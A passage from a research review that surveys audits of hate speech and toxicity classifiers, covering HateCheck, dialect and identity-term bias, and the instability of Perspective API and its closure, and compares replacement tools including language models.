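These tests changed the event, the definition of offensive speech and the base rate together, so they cannot show how much of the loss came from the new event. Ozler and colleagues kept the definition constant by using three collections with the same coding scheme. When they trained BERT on all three, its F1 for name-calling on development data rose from 0.70 to 0.80 for local politicians' tweets and from 0.65 to 0.81 for the Russian trolls' tweets. Examples from other collections can evidently help when they are labelled by the same rules, although the training data always included some tweets of the kind being tested.

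The competition tweets about Black Lives Matter, the election and Covid-19 would allow a cleaner test, because their labellers all came from one pool and judged the same thing. Researchers could train one model on two of the subjects and another on the same number of tweets from all three, then test both on the third subject. If the base rate were held constant, most of the remaining difference between the models would come from the change of subject.

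## Audits of wrongly flagged and missed speech

A classifier's F1 score reflects how often it is wrong, but not which posts it gets wrong. If the errors fall mainly on posts by or about one group, a platform that relies on the classifier will silence that group or leave it unprotected, even if the overall score is good. Researchers look for such patterns in two ways. A functional test gives the classifier short sentences, each written to test one ability, such as recognizing that somebody is denying a hateful statement rather than making one. A disparity audit compares error rates between groups, defined by who wrote the posts, whom the posts are about, or what language they are in.

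### HateCheck and its 29 tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known functional test, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. They kept 29 of 59 candidate abilities, all of which they could test with short English texts and a clear right answer. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

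Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is harmless but differs by only one word from the hateful "I hate immigrants". "I really can't stand cauliflower" is also harmless, because it expresses dislike of a vegetable. The researchers made most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and 3,728 sentences remained after the researchers removed the ambiguous ones.

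The researchers tested two BERT models, one fine-tuned on 24,783 labelled tweets and the other on 99,996, and Perspective's score for identity attacks with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how often each was right.

| Test | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Implicit derogation | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% |
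| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Praise of a group | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Denial of hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% |

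All three classifiers handled harmless swearing well, so they had learned more than a list of rude words. But they usually flagged sentences that quoted a hateful phrase in order to reject it. Over all the sentences, the BERT models were right 63% and 60% of the time, less than the 69% they would have got by flagging everything. Perspective was right 77% of the time.

The BERT model trained on the smaller collection correctly classified only 35% of the template sentences that mentioned women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The other BERT model did worst on sentences that mentioned disabled people, at 37%. Since the two models have the same design, their training data probably caused the difference. Perspective correctly classified about 80% of the sentences for every group.

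Failing a functional test is more informative than passing it. Passing shows only that a classifier avoids one weakness on a few dozen simple sentences, and it may still fail on real posts. HateCheck tests for hate speech, not toxicity, so it labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful.

### Why comparisons between groups can mislead

A disparity audit that compares AUC within each group can miss unequal treatment. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) simulates a classifier that gives inflated scores to every comment containing the word "short". Among those comments, toxic ones still usually score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall". But many harmless comments with "short" score higher than toxic comments with "tall", so a single threshold that catches those toxic comments would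 also flag the harmless ones.

Dixon and colleagues' solution, pinned AUC, mixes comments from one group with an equal number from the whole collection. Its values of 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for "tall" reveal the bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later added other threshold-free measures and a large test set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention.

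Groups can also have different error rates because the test contains harder sentences about some of them. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that language models seemed to wrongly flag harmless HateCheck sentences about some groups more than others. Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, and it disappeared when Wang and Song used only the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups.

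### Harmless sentences that name a group

Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, found that early toxicity models gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the Wikipedia comments used for training, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was

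0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58, or 58%.

A model can therefore reduce its training error by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity, and the training data contains few harmless uses that would correct this.

As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages with harmless uses of the affected words to the 127,820 training comments. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic, and balanced them by length because short comments were more often toxic. They then used 77,000 template sentences to measure how far the false positive rate for each identity word was from the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29%, but it rose by 5% when they added the same number of random passages instead. The chosen passages hardly changed AUC on ordinary comments (0.960 before and 0.959 after).

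This reduced the problem but did not solve it. In HateCheck, Perspective correctly classified most neutral mentions of a group but wrongly flagged 46% of the sentences that praised one. *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services in 2024, replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in otherwise identical sentences. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test.

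### African-American English

Dialect can raise a toxicity score even when a sentence names no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. The second sentence means the same thing in African-American English and is not an insult.

Sap and colleagues studied the two collections of tweets that Röttger and colleagues later used to train their BERT models. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive,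 respectively.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the disparity in the smaller collection, because it was higher for African-American English (94.3% against 87.5%). An accuracy of 94.3% with a false positive rate of 46.3% is possible only if crowd-workers had labelled at least 88% of the tweets in that dialect "offensive". The collection was not a typical sample of the dialect, because its creators had searched for terms from a hate speech list. The crowd-workers may also have mistaken friendly language for abuse. If so, 46.3% is an underestimate, because it leaves out harmless tweets that both the workers and the classifier called offensive.

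Sap and colleagues tried to improve the labels by telling workers more about the tweets. Separate groups judged a sample of 1,351 tweets. In 42.5% of cases, workers given no extra information said a tweet in African-American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among workers told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The share who were offended themselves fell from 26.9% with no extra information to 18.0% among those asked to consider race.

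The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much the false positive rate would fall. They also acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use a slur for their own group as a greeting or an expression of pride. Classifiers often flag these uses as hateful. Perspective wrongly flagged all 19 HateCheck sentences that contained a particular reclaimed racial slur. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested older language models on HateCheck with various definitions of hate speech. On average, Llama-3 misclassified 71% of reclaimed slurs but only 5% of hateful ones, so it flagged most slurs regardless of how they were used.

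Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether systems that might replace Perspective do better. They used 300 posts with three slurs, each judged by at least five members of the community concerned. They compared Perspective with four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation. None reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over the general models.

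Part of the disagreement may come from the test's design. The annotators were told to assume that a post's author belonged to the group, which a moderator often doesn't know. Two of the moderation systems could only flag a post as unsafe or harmful. Chance and Chang counted every such flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, but a system could have flagged a post for sexual content.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Information about the speaker and the conversation might help more.

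### Counterspeech

People who object to a hateful remark often quote it. "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" names a group and contains an insult, so a classifier that relies on such words will flag it. When HateCheck's counterspeech quoted the hateful words, Perspective was wrong 84% of the time. On the same kind of sentence, the older language models in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* were wrong 77% (Mistral), 85% (Flan-T5) and 94% (Llama-3) of the time, although their prompts included definitions of hate speech.

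Newer language models are much better at this. Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy on HateCheck, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. The lowest-scoring model therefore wrongly flagged at most 9.4% of the 1,165 harmless sentences, or about 110. Even if all of these were among HateCheck's 314 counterspeech sentences, the model was right about at least 65% of the counterspeech.

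HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may be in the models' training data, which could explain some of this improvement. Testing the models on counterspeech written after they were trained would show whether they can recognize it more generally.

### Implicit hate and the commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* measured how often commercial services miss implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or sarcasm rather than slurs. It used ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements. For comparison, here are the same services' results on Civil Comments, which contains more explicit abuse:

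| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, toxic missed | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI is probably a misprint. Half the ToxiGen statements were hateful, so at the 70.3% accuracy the paper reports, OpenAI would have missed about 54% of them.

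Google's service missed little explicit abuse because it flagged so much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews, although half were harmless. This might be tolerable if a person reviewed every flag, but a platform that automatically removed flagged posts would delete nearly all statements like these, including the harmless ones.

To find out why the services made mistakes, the researchers masked words in misclassified posts and measured how the scores changed. Words for minorities raised the scores of harmless posts, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones. The researchers also read a sample of the errors and disagreed with the dataset's label for 7% to 12% of the missed posts labelled hateful, depending on the service, so the true miss rates may be slightly lower.

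Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones, even though most hateful statements stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless statements. The researchers recommend clearer guidance on thresholds and classifiers that use more context, but they tested neither.

Replacing the classifier with a language model does not guarantee an improvement, especially outside English. Twelve language models recognized between 29% and 94% of the implicitly derogatory Tamil sentences in *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a functional test for Southeast Asian languages. Those sentences were all hateful, so a model that flags too much could also score well. Classifiers also miss some hateful posts because of deliberate misspellings.

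### German and Hindi

Perspective treats German text as more toxic than the same text in other languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, first noticed this in a random sample of 2.7 million European tweets. The median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English. The German originals typically scored 0.085 higher than their translations.

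Machine translation can soften insults, but this is unlikely to explain the higher scores in German. Italian tweets scored almost the same after translation into English, and the researchers obtained similar results when they translated Italian tweets into both German and English. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain little abuse in any language, also scored higher in German.

The median difference of 0.085 had a large effect on which tweets passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove ten times more of the German tweets than of their English translations. Across the thresholds the researchers tried, the median increase was about 430%. The bias also casts doubt on comparisons between countries, such as an earlier finding that German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones.

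The cause is unknown. More than 10% of the German results had one of a few exact scores, which suggests a fault in the model, but Nogara and colleagues found no words or characters that explained them. A platform could set a separate threshold for German or translate posts before scoring them. The researchers did not test whether either change would make moderation more accurate.

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) found in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* that Perspective missed a Hindi insult common on Indian social media. An English sentence containing the insult scored 0.10, but the same sentence with the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. Harmless regional words could also raise the score. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

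Ghosh and colleagues developed a way to find such words without labelled posts. From 73 million tweets in seven countries, they picked words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They put each word into 33 template sentences, measured how it changed the scores, and grouped words with similar effects. Raters from each country then judged how offensive the words were.

In India, one group of words, including "muslim" and "feminist", raised the toxicity scores of mild sentences. Indian raters found these words no more offensive than a group that barely changed the scores. They rated a group containing local slurs as more offensive, but Perspective recognized those slurs only weakly. The method therefore identifies words that need attention, although fixing the classifier still requires suitable training examples. Raters in Nigeria disagreed with the researchers' expectations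 about some word groups, which is a good reason to consult local people.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides functional tests in ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples. An audit with these tests would not show whether a classifier wrongly flags slurs that speakers of those languages have reclaimed.

### Language models that miss hate against women

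High overall accuracy does not mean that the newest models treat groups equally. Wang and Song compared a model's errors on one group with its errors on the other six, using identical sentences. For group *g*, the excess error is

Δ<sub>g</sub> = average over all templates of (*e*<sub>g</sub> − mean *e* of the other six groups),

where *e* is 1 if the model gets that version of the sentence wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women and the same sentence about one other group, the template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, to the average for women.

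Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women (9.8%), compared with an average of about 1.5% of the same sentences about other groups. This gap of 8.3 percentage points was larger than DeepSeek's (4.4) and GLM's (1.6). Hy4 did far better than the BERT models of 2020, but it still missed hate against women more often than hate against any other group.

The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 tended to describe a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught other versions. A model's explanation is not necessarily what caused its decision, but the pattern is too regular to be a few random slips.

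Wang and Song tried adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women remained, just as a better definition was not enough for reclaimed slurs. One model also started to miss more hate against immigrants, a group the definition does not name.

Combining several models may not reduce errors much. All four made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so a majority vote would repeat many of these mistakes. Many of the shared errors were on sentences that abuse an individual, which the models labeled hateful but HateCheck labels non-hateful. A platform that wants to remove such abuse would not consider these errors.

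### How often the tested cases occur

Audits do not measure how many mistakes a classifier makes on a real platform. HateCheck contains 314 counterspeech sentences written for the test, a number that does not reflect how common counterspeech is. The datasets in *Lost in Moderation* are not random samples of posts either. Perspective's false positive rate in that audit ranged from 1.2% on ToxiGen to 42.3% on HateXplain, a collection of short posts with more explicit language.

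Suppose a classifier wrongly flags half of all harmless posts that are hard to judge, such as counterspeech, and 1% of other harmless posts. If 10 of every 10,000 harmless posts on one platform are hard to judge, it will wrongly flag about 5 of those and 100 others. If 1,000 of every 10,000 are hard to judge on a second platform, it will wrongly flag about 500 of those and 90 others. The classifier would get the same score on a functional test for either platform, but it would wrongly flag nearly six times as many harmless posts on the second.

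A platform-wide average can also hide a serious problem for a few people. Reclaimed slurs may be rare on Twitter overall but common among a particular group of friends, whose posts would then be flagged repeatedly.

Measuring these frequencies requires people to label a large random sample of posts. If one post in 1,000 is counterspeech, the 3,000 tweets that Saveski and colleagues had people label would contain about three examples, too few to estimate an error rate. A sample the size of HateDay's, which has 240,000 tweets, would contain about 240.

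## Perspective API as a research instrument and what replaces it

Saveski, Avalle, Etta and their colleagues all measured toxicity with Perspective, as did researchers in several other fields. Hartmann and colleagues searched three research databases, traced the origins of public datasets and found 241 papers that used or studied the service.

| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
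| As one classifier to compare with others | 83 |
| To judge text in tests of language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter the text that language models learn from | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 (the middle three rows) used Perspective as a measuring tool, so its errors carried over into their results. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not obtain the full text of 57 candidate papers.

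Perspective became popular partly because it was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and came from a Google subsidiary. Once major benchmarks relied on it, anyone who wanted to compare new results with old ones had to use it too.

### What a score means

Part of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is that a comment is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the evidence does not support this as a general effect. They cite Saveski and colleagues' finding that toxic conversations have larger reply trees, and an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

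Neither result refutes the definition, because someone can leave a quarrel and keep scrolling, and a thread can lose some participants while it attracts others. But the results suggest that the same comment repels some readers and engages others, and a single score for all readers hides that difference. Perspective's training labels also record what annotators thought readers would do rather than what readers actually did.

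Perspective's definition of toxicity is loose enough that researchers have used the score to measure hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. Only some acknowledged the mismatch between the score and what they were measuring. Perspective's F1 for incivility in Congress was at most 0.33, which suggests that the mismatch can matter a great deal.

The number itself is also easy to misread. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, as Hartmann and colleagues report it, the company normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose that 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 in such a dataset are toxic. On a platform with a base rate of *b*, the chance that a comment with a score of *s* is toxic is then

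*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)),

provided that the platform's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the dataset. With a base rate of 5%, a score of 0.8 means a 17% chance that the comment is toxic. The score would have to exceed 0.95 before the comment was more likely to be toxic than not.

Researchers also chose their own thresholds. Saveski and colleagues used 0.531, Etta and colleagues 0.6, and Hua and colleagues 0.7. Each threshold may suit its own data, but the differences make the studies' toxicity rates hard to compare. Many papers did not report a threshold.

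Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. The limit does not affect 280-character tweets, but an insult in the final paragraph of a long Reddit post has no effect on the score, so comparisons between platforms or between short and long comments may be misleading.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But it gave users no version numbers and told them it could not announce every update.

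Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split in two. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and continues it, and Perspective scores the continuation.

The creators had scored the collection before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts with a later version of Perspective in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% drop, although these counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or above fell even more sharply, from 25,000 to 5,228.

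Nobody relabelled the prompts by hand, so the comparison cannot show which version was more accurate. The later version may have raised fewer false alarms or missed more toxicity.

The retraining also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text, among other things. HELM's maintainers scored each model's output when they added the model, so they had used different versions of Perspective for different models. Rescoring all the output in April 2023 changed the results of 13 models and the ranks of 24, because some models overtook others whose results had stayed the same. Many models had similar results, so OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its measured share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved.

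Changes to Perspective can also distort research on making language models less toxic. Researchers often test a new method themselves but copy the results of older methods from earlier papers. If Perspective has become more lenient since those papers, the new method looks better even if it makes no difference. One older method, UDDIA, was evaluated by taking the highest toxicity score among 25 outputs for each prompt and averaging those scores across prompts. That average fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although the outputs had not changed.

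Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison and recording the date. For benchmarks, they suggest scoring a fixed set of control sentences whenever maintainers add a new model. If those scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every older model. Once Perspective closes, researchers will not be able to rescore any of these texts with it.

### Circular evaluation

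A classifier trained on Perspective's labels can look excellent if it is also tested against them. Suppose people judge 100 of 1,000 comments to be toxic, and Perspective flags 60 of those plus 30 harmless comments that mention a minority. Tested against Perspective's labels, a classifier that copies Perspective exactly would get a perfect score, while one that agrees with people about every comment would be marked wrong on the 40 toxic comments Perspective missed and the 30 harmless ones it flagged.

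| Classifier | F1 against Perspective's labels | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies Perspective | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Agrees with people | 0.63 | 1.00 |

A researcher with only Perspective's labels to test against would choose a copy of Perspective over a perfect toxicity classifier. Something similar happened in the Fediverse study by Leonidou and colleagues, where GraphNLI's large lead disappeared once the labels no longer came from Detoxify.

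This circularity can extend beyond a single study. Developers at Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and researchers have used it to test finished models. Because Perspective flags too many harmless posts in African-American English, the filter removes a disproportionate amount of that dialect, and a model trained on the remaining text may handle it badly. A toxicity test with Perspective will not reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on published examples and have not measured the size of the effect.

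### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, and Perspective API ends on 31 December. The company is not helping users move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen and its own mission has changed.

To preserve a record of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues ran it on 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and published scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive includes Civil Comments, RealToxicityPrompts, HateDay and HateCheck. Each entry has six scores, the query date and an identifier, but not the text, which users must get from the original dataset. About 4% of the texts have no scores, mostly because Perspective does not support their language.

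Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, for example to find the threshold at which both flag the same share. They can't use it to score new texts, such as tweets about a future election. They also can't use it to recover the older versions of Perspective behind earlier papers, since all its scores date from one summer. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to annotators. They cite as a precedent Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that Meta handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

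They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and evidence of their biases, so outsiders could document many faults. Closed services may have just as many faults that nobody has been able to examine.

### The main replacements

The forum software Discourse has a plugin that uses Perspective. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on Discourse's support site, users who asked about the closure were advised to switch to general language models. One replied that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community, and another suggested trying a newer version. Researchers have the same options, but they also need to be able to repeat their measurements years later.

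| Tool | What it looks for | Can researchers keep the same version? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity as labelled in Jigsaw's datasets | Yes, by saving the model |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Thirteen fixed categories | Only while OpenAI offers it |
| Open-weight guard models | Categories in a written safety policy | Yes, by saving the model and the policy |
| General language models | Whatever the prompt describes | Yes if the weights are open, otherwise only while the provider offers it |

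Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective because it was trained on data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions. Its scores therefore reflect much the same definition of toxicity and have some of the same faults. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

OpenAI's endpoint is free, but Hartmann and colleagues object that its default name always points to the latest model, which can change without notice. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a dated version, as Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) did in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* with one from September 2024. OpenAI can still shut down a dated version, and it has already retired the endpoint's previous model.

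Guard models are language models trained to check text against a safety policy. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 to check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3's hate category to classify hate speech, which is only part of what Perspective's toxicity score covers. In Chance and Chang's test on reclaimed slurs, systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general language models.

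### Tests against human labels

The older tools have similar weaknesses. Becker and colleagues tested them on hate speech, using both text from language models and posts by people:

| Classifier | F1, text from language models | F1, posts by people |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Detoxify, version trained to reduce bias | 0.81 | 0.59 |
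| TweetHate, a hate speech classifier | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Results on machine-written text are evidently a poor predictor of performance on real posts. On posts written by people, both versions of Detoxify did better than Perspective, and TweetHate did better still. TweetHate had an advantage because it was the only one of the five classifiers built specifically for hate speech.

Changing classifiers also requires choosing a new threshold. Detoxify's F1 stayed about the same over a wide range of thresholds, while the F1 of Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint fell more steeply on either side of the best value. The original HateBench paper did not report its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues worked them out from its data. Using their own thresholds, they measured an F1 of 0.81 for the second version of Detoxify on texts where the original paper had found 0.73. They attribute the improvement to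 model updates, but the new threshold could explain some of it.

General language models have done much better than these tools in some tests. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied communities devoted to video games, mainly romance games for women. Two experienced players labelled 4,308 posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity with some extra rules. For example, swearing at a game did not count as toxic, but insulting its developers did.

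| Classifier | Weibo precision | Weibo recall | Weibo F1 | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 37% | 58% | 0.45 | 25% | 39% | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 41% | 12% | 0.18 | 17% | 6% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 80% | 0.82 | 74% | 57% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 72% | 0.75 | 78% | 78% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 40% | 0.55 | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
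| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9% | 40% | 0.15 | 4% | 37% | 0.08 |

About 4.5% of the Reddit posts were toxic, so a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.09. OpenAI's endpoint only matched that score, and the smallest DeepSeek model fell just below it. Size alone does not explain the differences between language models, because GPT-4o mini beat the larger GPT-4o on both platforms. GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged a post, but it missed 90% of the toxic posts on Reddit.

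The researchers chose Perspective's thresholds (0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit) to maximize its F1 on the same human labels, which should have helped it. They apparently chose the language models' prompt on those labels too. More importantly, the prompt included Jigsaw's definition and five labelled examples from these communities, while Perspective can't take instructions or examples. This is an advantage of language models, but it means the gap partly reflects how well each tool could adapt to the researchers' rules.

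Open-weight models can also follow a platform's written policy. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models Bluesky's one-sentence rules on rudeness, intolerance and threats, and compared their answers with decisions by Bluesky's moderators and labels from two of the researchers. On posts where the moderators and researchers agreed, recall was between 81% and 97% for the three open-weight models and between 72% and 98% for the four commercial ones. The false positive rates also overlapped, reaching 9% for the open-weight models and 7% for the commercial ones. Each open-weight model can run on a single consumer graphics card.

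These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because posts on which people agree are easier to classify. Even the lowest false positive rate for rudeness, 4%, would be a problem across a whole platform. Chou and colleagues drew on a sample of 4.3 million Bluesky posts, of which moderators had labelled only 26 as rude. The moderators surely missed some rude posts, but if nearly all the others were harmless, a model with this error rate would wrongly flag about 174,000.

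None of these tests used a sample of political tweets. The closest evidence is Hanley and Durumeric's test on social media comments. GPT-4o beat Perspective there too, but by less than the best models did in the game communities.

### Prompts, cost and changes of version

The choice of language model and prompt can affect results as much as the choice of threshold did with Perspective. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 766 Reddit posts about AI, 15% of which people had labelled toxic. All eight models received the same prompt, which included Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and some rules for borderline cases. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

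| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 98% | 0.67 | 29% |
| GLM-4-32B | 73% | 38% | 0.50 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73% | 79% | 0.76 | 16% |

A study that used GPT-5-mini without checking it would report almost four times as much toxicity as one that used GLM-4-32B on the same posts with the same definition. GPT-5.4-mini's total is close to the human total because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

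The wording of the prompt also matters. In the study of game communities, Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried a prompt with only definitions, one that took the model through several steps, and one that asked for a short reason with each label. F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 on Weibo and from 0.59 to 0.78 on Reddit. The prompt that asked for reasons did best, but the examples it included may account for the whole gain, since the paper reports identical results for the definitions-only prompt and for the best prompt without its examples. Even the lowest of these scores was well above Perspective's.

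Examples make each request longer and so more expensive. Requests with 15 examples cost about four times as much as requests with none, but using more than five brought little benefit, so the researchers settled on five.

Running a model on one's own computers avoids the fees but takes time. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) used Phi-4, an open-weight model, to classify 20 million chat messages by the streaming site Twitch's categories. This took about 306 hours on four professional graphics cards, even with 14% of the messages filtered out beforehand. At that speed, the 58.5 million tweets in Saveski and colleagues' archive would take about six weeks, and probably more because tweets tend to be longer than chat messages.

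Phi-4 is about the same size as the small DeepSeek model that failed in the game communities, but it reached an F1 of 94.5% on a public set of 5,000 English texts, compared with 92.3% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. On 100 Twitch messages, its agreement with three people averaged a kappa of 0.53, almost the same as their agreement with each other (0.55). Half of these messages were toxic, whereas Phi-4 labeled only 2.4% of the full collection as toxic, so the check provides little evidence of how much toxicity the model missed in the full collection.

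Commercial providers may block the posts that researchers want to classify. When Chou and colleagues used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service to look for threats, a safety filter blocked 324 posts before the model could answer. The researchers counted every blocked post as a "yes", so some of the recall they report for commercial models comes from the filter. If a provider changed such a filter, a study's results could change even if the model stayed the same.

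Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so a borderline post might be labelled toxic in one run and harmless in the next. Chou and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but Azure did not support the setting.

For new research, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, and human labels wherever possible. Researchers who use a language model should also publish its prompt and settings. Other people could then run the same model on the same posts even after its maker stops supporting it, which will not be possible with Perspective.

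## Field experiments and observations of moderation in use

Testing a detector against human labels measures how often it is wrong, but not how much work it creates for moderators or how people react when a platform acts on its scores. Researchers have studied the workload with random samples of real posts, and the reactions with experiments that hid posts, reordered feeds or replied to insults.

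### A day of Twitter and the moderators' workload

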